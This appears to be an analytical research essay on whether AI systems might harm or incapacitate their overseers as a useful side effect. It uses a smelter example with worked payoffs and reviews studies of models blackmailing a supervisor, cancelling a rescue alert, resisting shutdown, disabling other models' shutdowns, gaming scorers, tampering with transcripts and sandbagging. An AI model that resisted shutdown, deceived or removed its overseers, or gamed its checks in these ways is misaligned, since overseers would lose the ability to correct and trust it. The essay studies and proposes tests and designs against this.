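Even if an incentive doesn't show what an AI will do, we can calculate how the incentive should change when oversight changes. Suppose the owners tell the crew to be stricter, and the probability that the crew will stop a hot run rises from 0.3 to 0.6. A shutdown still loses 60 units, so the removal benefit doubles to 0.6 × 60 = 36, and a hot run with a healthy crew is now worth 100 − 36 = 64. Suppose the cool run yields 75. The removal benefit was idle before the change, because a hot run with a healthy crew was worth 82, but it is now decisive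 because that run is worth less than the cool one.

An indifferent AI would run the furnace hot both before and after, so an observer who watched only the furnace would see no difference. But the AI would now give up as many as 36 units to close the damper. If the downsides were the same as before, it would try if it put its chance of success above 65 per cent, down from 83.

A pure side effect wouldn't show this pattern. Suppose the furnace's smoke also sickens villagers downwind who have no way to stop it. An AI indifferent to their health would make no effort to ensure they fell ill, however strict the crew became. An evaluator could therefore vary the chance of intervention and check whether the AI's efforts to cause a harm rise and fall with it. If they do, the harm probably helps the AI by preventing something the victims might have done.

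Stricter oversight can also lead an AI that had no wish to harm anybody to want its crew incapacitated. At a shutdown probability of 0.3, the AI with a harm cost of 20 would give up as much as 2 units to protect its crew. At 0.6, it would give up as much as 16 to incapacitate them. Its preference reverses when the probability passes one third, even though its goal and its concern for the crew stay the same. At 0.6 the benefit is decisive, so any AI whose harm cost is low enough for it to choose the hot run would also want the crew incapacitated.

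Strict supervision would work if the fumes couldn't reach the crew. Raising the probability that they stop a hot run to 0.6 would reduce the value of a hot run to 64, below the 75 for a cool run, so the AI would choose the cool run, as the owners hoped. The problem arises when the crew is both strict and exposed to the fumes. The incentive to remove them also shrinks as they intervene less often. If the AI gives them cause to stop only one hot run in twenty, removing them is worth 3 units.

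Two things could spoil the test. Clark notes that the discount rises with the probability of intervention only if the average loss stays the same. If the stricter crew often just turned the heat down for an hour, so that the average loss fell to 25 units, the removal benefit would be 0.6 × 25 = 15, which is less than before. The AI might also take the crew's new strictness as a sign that hot runs were a mistake. It could then come to value their judgement more, which would make it less willing to close the damper.

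## Can a reckless AI cause an irreversible catastrophe without seeking power?

The smelter's crew are a few people in one building, so if fumes overcome them at night, the owners can still come in the next morning, cut the power and call an ambulance. Anyone who expects AI to cause human extinction, or to end people's control of their future for good, has to explain why nobody would intervene. The usual explanation is that the AI would stop anyone who tried, which is why so much of the debate about AI catastrophe concerns power-seeking rather than carelessness.

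### Why careless harm looks correctable

Carlsmith's 2021 report is about existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to "notice, contain, and correct" a problem before it became existential if the AI causing it doesn't seek power, since such an AI has limited means and won't resist being stopped.

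Carlsmith argues that as the harm gets worse, more people have a reason to stop it, and no opponent is trying to prevent them. He grants that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than nuclear waste is, because they are optimised to copy themselves, although they lack agency and intelligence. These cases somewhat weaken his argument, since a pathogen can spread too fast for people to contain even though it has no plan to defeat them.

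Holden Karnofsky draws a similar contrast in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He thinks an AI that aims for the wrong state of the world is much more dangerous than one that only does incidental damage. The smelter AI fits both descriptions. It aims for as much metal as possible, which is the wrong state of the world if its owners also want a healthy crew, and its damage is incidental to that aim.

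### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Alexander Turner, whose theorem about agents that avoid being switched off came up earlier, has also proposed the more general catastrophic convergence conjecture: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." A goal is unaligned if at least one of the best ways to pursue it is something people wouldn't want. An event is a catastrophe for an agent if it destroys the agent's ability to get what it wants.

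Turner bases the conjecture on two claims. The first is that people's long-term prospects remain fairly good as long as they control the future, so a catastrophe has to involve losing that control. The second is that, realistically, an AI has a reason to take control from people only to gain power for its own goal.

Turner's conjecture covers only the best possible policies for a goal, which a trained system may not follow. It applies to a single capable AI acting in the real world or somewhere comparably complex, and leaves out the combined effects of many people deploying many systems. Turner also allows exceptions, such as an unaligned AI that would be harmless because its best policy is to do nothing, or an AI that could set off a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid, without seeking power. The conjecture was first about "outer alignment", the fit between what developers reward and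 what they want, but Turner later dropped that restriction. When he presented the conjecture, he treated reward functions as specifying an AI's goals, which he has since called a misconception.

One reader pointed out that people teleported to the moon would tend to die because of the lack of oxygen, but giving them oxygen wouldn't save them. Similarly, the conjecture could be right that AIs would tend to cause catastrophes because of incentives to seek power, but an AI without those incentives could still cause one.

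A reckless AI can do this through dual-role harms, which are side effects that also remove obstacles to its goal. Such harms can take control away from people even if the AI never set out to take it. Suppose an AI runs a smelter whose fumes disable its overseers and spread far enough to be catastrophic. If the AI would have run the smelter the same way without the benefit of disabling people, that benefit doesn't explain the catastrophe. If the benefit decided the AI's choice, Turner's claim that catastrophes tend to happen because of power-seeking incentives fits much better.

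### Harms that disable their own correction

Carlsmith assumes that people can notice, contain and correct the harm, but the harm itself may incapacitate them. If a cheap solvent makes the night inspector ill, nobody notices the readings, and if fumes overcome a smelter's crew, nobody in the control room can contain them. A harm that incapacitated everyone who could respond would last without the AI taking any separate step against them. Recklessness could then cause irreversible harm, but only under demanding conditions.

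The harm has to disable people before they can stop it. If the fumes overcome people within 5 minutes, a crew that needs 20 minutes to work out what is wrong and shut down the furnace will be too late. An alarm that lets them shut it down in 3 minutes would give them enough time. A slow harm can also disable people before they can stop it, if its symptoms appear only after most of them have had a dangerous dose.

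The harm must also reach everyone who could respond. Suppose any one of 20 teams in different places could shut the system down, and the harm incapacitates each team with probability 0.9. If these outcomes are independent, the probability of incapacitating all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. If all the teams breathe the same air, so that the harm reaches either all of them or none, the probability is 0.9. A power-seeking AI would look for any team still able to respond, but a reckless AI wouldn't, so its harm has to reach everyone through something they share, such as air, water or a power grid.

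Without seeking power, an AI can cause an irreversible catastrophe only if it already controls something that affects everyone. This is Carlsmith's point about existing power, and it is reassuring only as long as people don't give AI that much control. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a summary of several accounts of how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, includes one by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In his account, early disasters alert people to the danger, but people depend too heavily on AI to do much about it. Later, one AI does something catastrophic, and other automated and human systems fail in a cascade. The AI systems in Christiano's story act deliberately, but heavy dependence would make a careless system just as hard to switch off. The review raises the question of why people wouldn't protect themselves by, for example, requiring human decision-makers in the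 military, and the same question applies to a careless AI.

Many moderately powerful AIs might also have a wide reach together. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could outnumber people and defeat them by coordinating. Careless AIs might not need to coordinate. If a thousand smelters ran copies of the same AI, a rise in the price of metal could lead all of them to turn up their furnaces on the same night. Each accident would be local, but neighbouring plants couldn't send help because their own crews would be hurt too.

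The AI must also be able to operate without people if the harm is only temporary. If everyone is unconscious for a day, the smelter soon runs out of ore or electricity, and people wake up and repair what they can. To keep people incapacitated permanently, the AI would need its own power, supplies and maintenance. If the harm kills everyone, it is irreversible even if the AI doesn't survive. In Turner's example, the AI that mismanages the grid might be destroyed in the war it caused.

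An AI that understood how much it depends on people would have a reason to avoid such an outcome, but only if its goal extended far enough into the future. In his later essay, Carlsmith makes a long enough time horizon one of the conditions for power-seeking, since an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to acquire extra computing power and use it. An AI can be reckless without a long time horizon. A smelter AI that cares only about tonight's batch has no use for power tomorrow, but the crew's collapse is still worth 18 units to it tonight. It also has no reason to preserve the people who would deliver ore in the morning.

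### Losing one control room and losing all of them

Most dual-role harms would remove only local oversight. The crew may suffer permanent injuries, but the owners, the electricity company and the government can still intervene. The AI gains time. If it only uses that time to keep making metal, it will still be doing so when the owners arrive, and Carlsmith's argument holds.

The argument fails if the AI uses the time to lock the owners out. That would be power-seeking by any definition, even though carelessness created the opportunity. An indifferent AI that expected the owners to stop the furnace would have a reason to lock them out, just as it had a reason to close the damper. For a maximiser that cares about future batches, recklessness may last only until it has an easy way to keep people out. A catastrophe caused by recklessness alone is easier to imagine if one event does all the damage,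 or if the AI's goal is too short-term to make locking people out worthwhile.

A local loss could also help a different AI. Carlsmith uses the term "global vulnerability" for conditions in which people stay in control only because AI systems choose not to seek power and active efforts to restrict them succeed. If a reckless AI's fumes incapacitated the staff restraining a power-seeking AI nearby, the reckless AI would have removed an obstacle to a takeover in which it had no interest. It would get no removal benefit from their injuries, so a test that measured only benefits to the AI doing the harm would miss the danger.

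### Why would an AI kill everyone?

Writers who expect AI to cause human extinction often combine reasons that play different parts in an AI's plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots*, Yudkowsky said on a podcast that something very powerful and indifferent to you tends to wipe you out "on purpose or as a side effect". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described very smart machines rearranging the world for their own strange purposes, with people dying as a side effect.

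Soares gave a fuller answer in an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, which assumes that the AI is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI might enclose the sun to collect its energy, and people would die as the Earth froze. Their deaths would be purely a side effect, like the blackout in Carlsmith's grid case, because the AI would get the same energy if people found another way to keep warm. The AI might also burn living things as fuel. It would then be using people's bodies, which Quinn called opportunistic. Some suggest that the AI could mine asteroids instead, but Soares replies that it could do both. It would have a reason to burn living things as long as they contain more energy than it takes to extract it.

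Soares's other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. People alone might be no match for the AI, but a rival superintelligence could interfere with almost anything the AI went on to do. That makes people a standing obstacle, and he thinks it would probably be easier for the AI to take them apart than to monitor them closely enough to stop every attempt to build a rival.

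*The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, emphasises obstacles more generally. If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, people who get in its way are obstacles in the same sense as a wall, and so are attempts to shut the AI down or change its goal. The comparison fits an indifferent AI well, but people, unlike walls, can notice that they are about to be harmed, and may become obstacles for that reason.

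Soares calls the AI's decision "overdetermined" because he thinks its desire for resources would be enough to make it kill everyone, even without the threat of a rival. If so, guaranteeing the AI that it would have no rivals would save nobody, because it would still take the sun. Moving people to where their bodies weren't worth burning wouldn't save them either. His prediction therefore depends less on the line between recklessness and power-seeking, but it depends heavily on the AI's complete indifference.

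Christiano disputes that assumption in a reply beneath the post. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Keeping the Earth habitable would slow its expansion by about a month. Even a tiny preference for or against people's survival, he argues, would outweigh these gains. In the smelter example, one part in a billion of a 100-unit run is 0.0000001 units, so an AI with any harm cost above that would spare the crew.

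*Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, denies that an AI is likely to care even that much. It also denies that people would be useful enough to keep, since they are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether an AI would give harm to people a tiny weight or none, which the smelter calculations can't settle.

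Christiano thinks an AI takeover would be about as likely as not to involve billions of deaths. He considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely cause. A delay of a few days hardly matters to AIs as a whole, but one of them could lose most of its share if a rival moves first. An AI in that position might ruin people's habitat in its hurry to build, killing them as a side effect of its competition with other AIs. Christiano also thinks a weak AI might kill people during a takeover because it couldn't otherwise be sure they were no threat. He considers both of these more likely causes of death than pure indifference. Soares disagrees about drawn-out conflict because he expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

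An AI could also take over without causing human extinction. Another commenter, assuming that a misaligned AI had taken over, roughly estimated a 50 per cent chance that it would kill more than 99 per cent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill the rest. This implies a one-in-three chance of extinction after a takeover. The commenter later added that mass death and extinction now seemed notably less likely.

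### Too weak to be worth removing

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that if AIs become far more capable than people, human weakness would make it easy for them to kill everyone but would also leave them almost no reason to. He compares killing people to remove a threat with Jeff Bezos stealing from a minimum-wage worker because the worker threatens his power. In Barnett's view, trying to take over the world is risky, and AIs could become much richer than people simply by selling their labour. They would also benefit from stable property laws, which would protect them from one another. Societies with good institutions don't seize the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would wonder whether they were next.

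This is a strong argument about removal, because the benefit of removing people shrinks to nothing as the probability that they intervene approaches zero. Soares's worry about a rival superintelligence shows why even a small probability might matter, since the AI could lose an enormous amount to a rival. But an AI can avoid that loss in other ways. A commenter on his post estimates that several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with the energy needed to keep the person alive. If so, the AI would give up no more to kill people than it would to guard them, just as the smelter AI would give up no more for the damper than for a safety briefing.

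Weakening human overseers does nothing to reduce an AI's side effects and can make them worse. Suppose the smelter's crew have respirators, but the smoke from a hot run sickens a village downwind. The crew stop hot runs with probability 0.3, so a hot run is worth 82 to the AI. If a cool run yields 90, the AI runs cool, so the crew's power to stop hot runs protects the village. If the owners take away most of that power and the probability of a shutdown falls below one in six, a hot run is worth more than 90. The AI then runs hot and makes the villagers ill, although it gains nothing from their illness or the crew's absence.

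Barnett could reply that the law would still protect the village. AIs that wanted secure property might enforce laws that also gave people an income, either from their own capital or from something like a pension. But the laws that powerful AIs need to trade with one another don't have to guarantee people clean air. His critics add that people would eventually have almost nothing to trade, and that the raw materials in their cities might be worth more than their labour. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it didn't stop people from sending horses to glue factories once they had cars.

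### Forecasts and warning signs

Carlsmith estimated in 2021 that the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was about 5 per cent, and by May 2022 he had raised this to more than 10 per cent. His estimate multiplies the probabilities of six claims. One is that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, and another is that this power-seeking will grow until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered. An AI that poisoned all its overseers to get more metal might satisfy every claim except the one about seeking power. His estimate covers that catastrophe only if disabling the overseers counts as an active effort to gain power. If it counts as recklessness instead, its probability has to be estimated separately. *Threat Model Literature Review* treats the 5 per cent as a lower bound, partly because some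 dangerous scenarios don't satisfy all of his assumptions.

The separate estimate would depend on different facts. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. For a reckless AI, the second question becomes an engineering question about how many people one system's accident could reach at once and whether anyone outside its reach could shut the system down. A second control room in another town may be enough against a careless AI, though it does little against one that is determined to disable both.

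The classification also affects how much we can infer from a good safety record. An AI that seeks power has a reason to behave well while it is weak, so a long run without incidents may be weak evidence of what it will do later. A reckless AI isn't hiding anything, so if it cares too little about people, it should cause small accidents before large ones, provided its circumstances don't change too much. But the smelter AI would have a spotless record only until the first night the cool run yielded less than 100 units.

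Small accidents are useful as warnings only if somebody can report them. When an accident disables the people who keep the records, investigators will tend to learn only about the small accidents that hurt somebody else. An illness among night inspectors therefore deserves more attention than the same illness among office staff, even if nobody suspects the AI of causing it deliberately. Investigators of the 2026 security-exercise incidents, which Anthropic attributed to recklessness, would have reason to ask both how much damage there was and whether any of it made the AI harder to watch or stop.

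## What does the behaviour of existing AI agents show?

AI agents have let fictional people die in simulations, interfered with commands to shut down, and broken into a real company's computers. None of these cases involved a physical injury to a real person. A model that cancels a call for help in a made-up office may not do the same in a real one, and damaging a log doesn't show that an agent would hurt the person who reads it. These cases are therefore only indirect evidence about the smelter AI.

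In each case, the agent may have sought the damage, welcomed it or ignored it. An agent seeks damage if it takes a step that makes sense only because of the damage, as the smelter AI does when it closes the damper. It welcomes damage that helps it but results from a step it had another reason to take, such as turning up the furnace. It ignores damage that makes no difference to its goal, as Carlsmith's grid AI does with the blackout.

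### A simulated executive

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), a study conducted with Anthropic, tested sixteen language models as email assistants at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, as described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), Claude 4 could infer from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Some models used blackmail even when the only threat they faced was being replaced, and explicit safety instructions didn't eliminate the behaviour.

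In another scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room, where heat and lack of oxygen would kill him unless he was rescued. An automatic alert went to the emergency services, but the model could cancel it. Cancelling it would both kill the executive and stop him from replacing the model, and most of the models were willing to do so in at least some runs.

This case is closer to the damper case than to the furnace case, although it looks like a dual-role harm, because cancelling the alert does nothing except stop an ambulance from being sent. A model that understood the situation and cancelled the alert was therefore seeking the executive's death, or at least what would follow from it. The scenario suggests that some models will give Kamm's extra push in a story. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would accept a useful injury as a by-product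 of ordinary work.

It also leaves open whether the model cancelled the alert because it would benefit from removing the executive. The model might have treated the alert as a false alarm, or continued a scenario that resembled the plot of a thriller. One could check this by repeating the scenario with a different executive who had no plans to replace the model. If the model cancelled the alert just as often, the threat of replacement would not be the reason.

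The blackmail case also differs because the supervisor has to be alive and at work to cancel the shutdown. The model is using him, as Quinn's opportunistic agents use their victims, so we can't infer from the blackmail results how readily a model would remove an overseer who was an obstacle.

### Shutting down before the work is done

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran a simpler test that involved no harm to anyone, real or fictional. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that it would be shut down if it requested the next problem. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

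Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined whether these models were trying to survive or were unsure which instruction took priority. Its researchers ran a modified version of the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each set of instructions. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting the model as compliant only if it requested the next problem immediately, so even a brief look at the files counted as non-compliance.

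| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| A shutdown notice partway through the task | 7% |
| The same, with an advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with a statement that shutdown takes priority and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| A shutdown request only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

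OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three sets of instructions. Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions caused the original resistance, and that the test was too noisy to reveal any mild preference for survival. It regards the results as evidence of a risk of accidents more than of models with their own agenda.

Palisade's own clarified prompts were less effective. Thorstad reports that an instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 2 per cent in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". However, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter prompting. Palisade varied both the placement and the wording of its instructions,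 which may explain the difference.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post thought it had missed the point, because the models did notice that avoiding shutdown would help with the task but gave explicit instructions more weight. The commenter argued that developers could keep adding instructions against harmful shortcuts but couldn't anticipate all of them. Another commenter replied that the results show only a narrow form of this reasoning, in which a model protects its current task, and are not evidence that training has given models a general tendency to preserve themselves.

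The removal benefit helps explain why the two sides can accept the same data. Once a model has submitted its answers, blocking a shutdown no longer helps it complete the task, so the removal benefit is zero. Full compliance at that point is evidence against a drive to survive for its own sake, but we would also expect it from a model that had resisted shutdown to finish the task. Similarly, a model may comply with a clear instruction because the instruction removes its confusion, or because the instruction outweighs the benefit of finishing the maths.

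When a model actively interfered with the shutdown, it was trying to undermine human control, because the interference had no other use. But the model stood to gain only a few more maths answers, and it couldn't finish the task without preventing the shutdown. Thorstad also points out that the models weren't doing anything harmful when they were told to stop. Their resistance is weak evidence of whether they would resist if continuing would hurt people.

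### Protecting other models

Newer models have also interfered with the shutdown of other AI systems. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. In 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a history of friendly interactions. Gemini 3 Pro showed the most extreme behaviour overall.

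Shutting down another model need not hinder the first model's own task, so the benefit of removing an obstacle doesn't obviously explain these results. The model may have imitated loyalty between colleagues, or treated the friendly history as a hint about what the researchers wanted. Either way, it tried to weaken people's control over the other model.

A separate team at Google DeepMind found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless their prompts emphasised the importance of achieving a goal. According to Fortune, the team also found such language very rare in the prompts that businesses use. Song, of the Berkeley team, said her group's prompts had not contained it. This language explains some self-preservation, but it may not explain why models protect other models.

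### Damage on the way to finishing a job

Developers' system cards describe behaviour in real work, where models have more ordinary reasons for what they do. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model tried to get around restrictions on internet access in about 0.05 per cent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 per cent. Whenever it succeeded, it used the access only to complete its task. The reviewers found no sign of unexpected coherent goals.

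Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a similar pattern in internal use. Attempts to get around safeguards or reach services without permission occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (the model's responses). These attempts were aimed at completing the user's task rather than at an independent goal. At that rate, a million completions could still include up to 100 such attempts.

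These actions differ from the episode in which Mythos Preview stopped other people's evaluation jobs as well as the one it was asked to stop. The other jobs weren't obstacles to its task, so it ignored that damage. A network restriction does obstruct a model's task, so a model that gets around one is trying to defeat a control, even if it has no general goal of defeating controls.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that analyses of its internal workings indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. This awareness doesn't show what the model was aiming at, since the tactical bomber also knows that his bombs will kill civilians but doesn't aim to kill them.

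Newer models seem to cause less of this damage in tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that the failure rate on a test of destructive actions in working computer systems was 25.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 per cent for the final Mythos Preview. But tests before release can miss the worst behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that a 24-hour assessment of Mythos Preview missed the most concerning actions, which were discovered only during monitored internal use.

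### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, the agents had to exploit specified software flaws, but some of the tasks were impossible. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research and found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

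The investigators looked for motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the program that scored their work, and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for roughly 30 per cent. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an effort to learn how the scorer worked.

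If this is right, the agents sought access to Hugging Face's computers to get a passing score. Harming the company was apparently not one of their goals, and the attack did not help them by disabling its staff. The attack did real damage, but Hugging Face had no part in supervising the agents, so the incident is not an example of the smelter problem.

Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It held back because of the ethical risk but continued with the rest of the attack. This resembles the behaviour of an agent that gives a small weight to avoiding harm, so it avoids damage it has no use for but accepts damage that helps it reach its goal. However, one agent's recorded reasoning is not enough to establish this.

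Some agents also altered parts of their own transcripts to mislead the automated scorer. METR found altered entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and all the alterations were small and obvious tests. It found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. But people investigating the incident relied on the same transcripts. If more extensive changes had misled the investigators too, the agents would have weakened human oversight while trying to cheat the scorer. That would have had the structure of a dual-role harm, except that the agents would have damaged records rather than harmed people.

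### Why an agent's reasoning doesn't settle its aim

METR's finding depends on what the agents wrote while they worked, and on how other AI systems interpreted it. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. These copies made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators didn't have time to check in detail how motives had been classified, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

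A model's account of an action can depend on how it is asked, so even a perfect reader could get the wrong answer from a transcript. A commenter on *Why did my model do that?* cites a guessing game in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had looked up the secret number. The model called this legitimate 80 per cent of the time when asked about it as its own action, but never when shown the same record as an outside observer. The commenter doubts that the model was lying about something it knew to be cheating. It may have no fixed view of its own conduct for an investigator to uncover.

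A sincere statement can also be incomplete. The smelter AI could truthfully write "I am running hot to make more metal" in every version of the example. This is true even when it runs hot only to disable a crew that might have stopped a cool run, because the crew's collapse helps it make metal. So even if the AI didn't mention the crew, their collapse could still have played a part in its choice.

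The agent may also believe that none of the harm is real. Google DeepMind used a language model to classify Gemini's reasoning in the runs where it failed to comply. In 33 per cent of those runs, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. There were fewer failures after an advance warning, but the figure for those was 89 per cent. A model that thinks it is solving a puzzle may interfere with a shutdown without meaning to escape anyone's control.

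Behaviour seen in only one situation has the same weakness. *Model Incrimination* makes the general point that a concerning action can come from confusion, so the action alone doesn't establish misalignment. A better approach is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes.

In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya told models that scoring above 50 per cent on an arithmetic test would lead developers to withhold them from use and make them unlearn what they knew. DeepSeek R1 scored 50 per cent or less in 60.5 per cent of runs, although it could answer nearly all the questions. Its reasoning showed that it often took the instructions to mean that the user wanted a low score. When the researchers made the user's intention clearer, the share of low-scoring runs fell to 4.2 per cent for R1 and from 31.6 per cent to zero for OpenAI's o3,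 so the low scores were mostly attempts to follow instructions rather than self-preservation.

### An experiment with a switch and a fan

To test whether an agent hurts people because they might interfere, an experimenter would keep the harm the same and change only the people's ability to interfere. Suppose an AI runs a simulated smelter that is already committed to a hot batch. The fumes will overcome the crew unless the AI turns on a fan, which doesn't use energy the AI needs or affect the yield. The crew and the fumes are the same in every run, but the crew's switch stops the furnace in half of the runs and controls only the lights in the rest.

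Like the free ventilation considered earlier, the fan rules out the explanation that the agent only wanted more metal. In this test the agent determines whether the harm occurs, whereas Ward and colleagues' behavioural test guarantees the outcome.

The smelter's usual figures are 100 units for a hot run that nobody can stop and 82 for one that a healthy crew might stop. We can use these figures to make a prediction for each harm penalty.

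| Harm cost | Working switch, fan off | Working switch, fan on | Lights only, fan off | Lights only, fan on | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 82 | 100 | 100 | Leaves the fan off if the switch works, and otherwise has no preference |
| 10 | 90 | 82 | 90 | 100 | Leaves the fan off only if the switch works |
| 20 | 80 | 82 | 80 | 100 | Turns the fan on in both cases |

The middle row would be the most revealing result. If an agent protects people when they can't stop it but lets them collapse when they can stop it, it is responding to that ability. An agent that had merely overlooked the fumes should forget the fan about equally often in both cases. If a difference appeared, the experimenter could make the crew more likely to use the switch and check whether the agent left the fan off more often, as the earlier calculation about stricter oversight predicts.

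The experiment would have to avoid the problems that spoiled earlier ones. Both versions should state that the crew are entitled to use their switch and that the fan is there to protect them. Otherwise, an agent might think its instructions required it to prevent interruptions. Gerson and Aditya warn against giving a model both a bad action and a justification for it, so the prompt shouldn't point out that unconscious people can't stop a furnace. The descriptions of the two switches should be equally long and prominent, because merely drawing attention to the crew might change how often the agent remembers the fan.

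The experiment also needs enough runs to detect a difference. If an agent left the fan off in 10 per cent of runs with the lights switch and 20 per cent with the working one, about 200 runs with each switch would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. But if it left the fan off only once in 10,000 runs, an experiment of that size would probably include no such run.

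UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* comes closest to this design among the studies above. The institute, a British government body that tests AI systems, built 11 simulated environments and varied 12 features of them independently. It ran more than 600,000 tests on 23 models. Six features were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing its own goals. Examples include whether people were monitoring the agent or threatening its continued operation. The other six included the date of the scenario and explicit instructions not to misbehave.

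Strategic features explained roughly half of the variation in unsanctioned behaviour. Giving a model an explicit goal and implying that the people around it had different aims each multiplied the rate of this behaviour by about 1.5. Confusion therefore doesn't fully explain the behaviour, although instructions also had large effects. UK AISI found no clear trend towards more strategic behaviour in more capable models, but some evidence that they were more sensitive to conflicts over goals. It cautions that a conflict might increase misbehaviour by making the opportunity to misbehave more noticeable, rather than by giving the model a reason to do so.

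That study measured many kinds of unsanctioned action. The smelter experiment needs a single harm that stays the same while the victims' ability to interfere changes, and the agent must be able to prevent that harm without giving anything up. Without both conditions, a higher rate of misconduct under threat could reflect a general readiness to break rules and would not show that the agent gave less protection to the people who could stop it.

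An experiment on real computers could test whether an agent damages monitoring, without endangering anyone. The agent would be told to end one job on a shared server. It could end only that job or end every job, which would take at least as much effort. In half of the runs, one of the other jobs would let a person watch the agent and stop it. In the rest, that job would be a colleague's unrelated calculation. If the agent ended every job more often when one of them was the monitor, it would be hard to attribute the damage to carelessness. That still wouldn't show that the agent would poison the person watching the screen, since it might treat injuring someone as far more serious than interrupting a program.

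## Can an AI be designed so that removing people gains it nothing?

If an experiment showed that an agent left its crew in the fumes only when the crew could stop it, its designers would want to change what it gains from their collapse. They could give the AI no credit for metal it produces only because the crew is absent. They could also penalize it whenever people get hurt. These changes have different effects, and the smelter example shows why an AI may need both.

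### Withholding credit and charging for harm

Suppose the crew object only to hot runs. If the designers give the AI no credit for what it gains by removing the crew, it values the hot run at 82 units of metal instead of 100, even when it knows that the fumes will overcome them. It then prefers a cool run worth 90. It also has no reason to use the damper to send the fumes back into the control room, because that would add nothing to the 82. But if the cool run yields only 75, the AI still runs the furnace hot and the crew collapse, because it gives their health no weight, even though it isn't trying to disable them.

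A penalty for harm deals with that indifference. But if the AI gets full credit, the penalty must outweigh both the extra metal and the benefit of removing people. The cool run is worth 75 units, so the penalty must exceed 100 − 75 = 25 units for the AI to keep the furnace cool. If credit for the removal is withheld, the penalty only has to exceed the value of the extra metal, which is 82 − 75 = 7 units.

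| Design | What the AI counts a hot run as | Choice if a cool run yields 75 | Choice if a cool run yields 90 | Pays 1 unit to close the damper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit, no harm cost | 100 | Hot | Hot | Yes |
| Credit withheld, no harm cost | 82 | Hot | Cool | No |
| Full credit, harm cost 20 | 80 | Hot | Cool | No |
| Full credit, harm cost 26 | 74 | Cool | Cool | No |
| Credit withheld, harm cost 8 | 74 | Cool | Cool | No |

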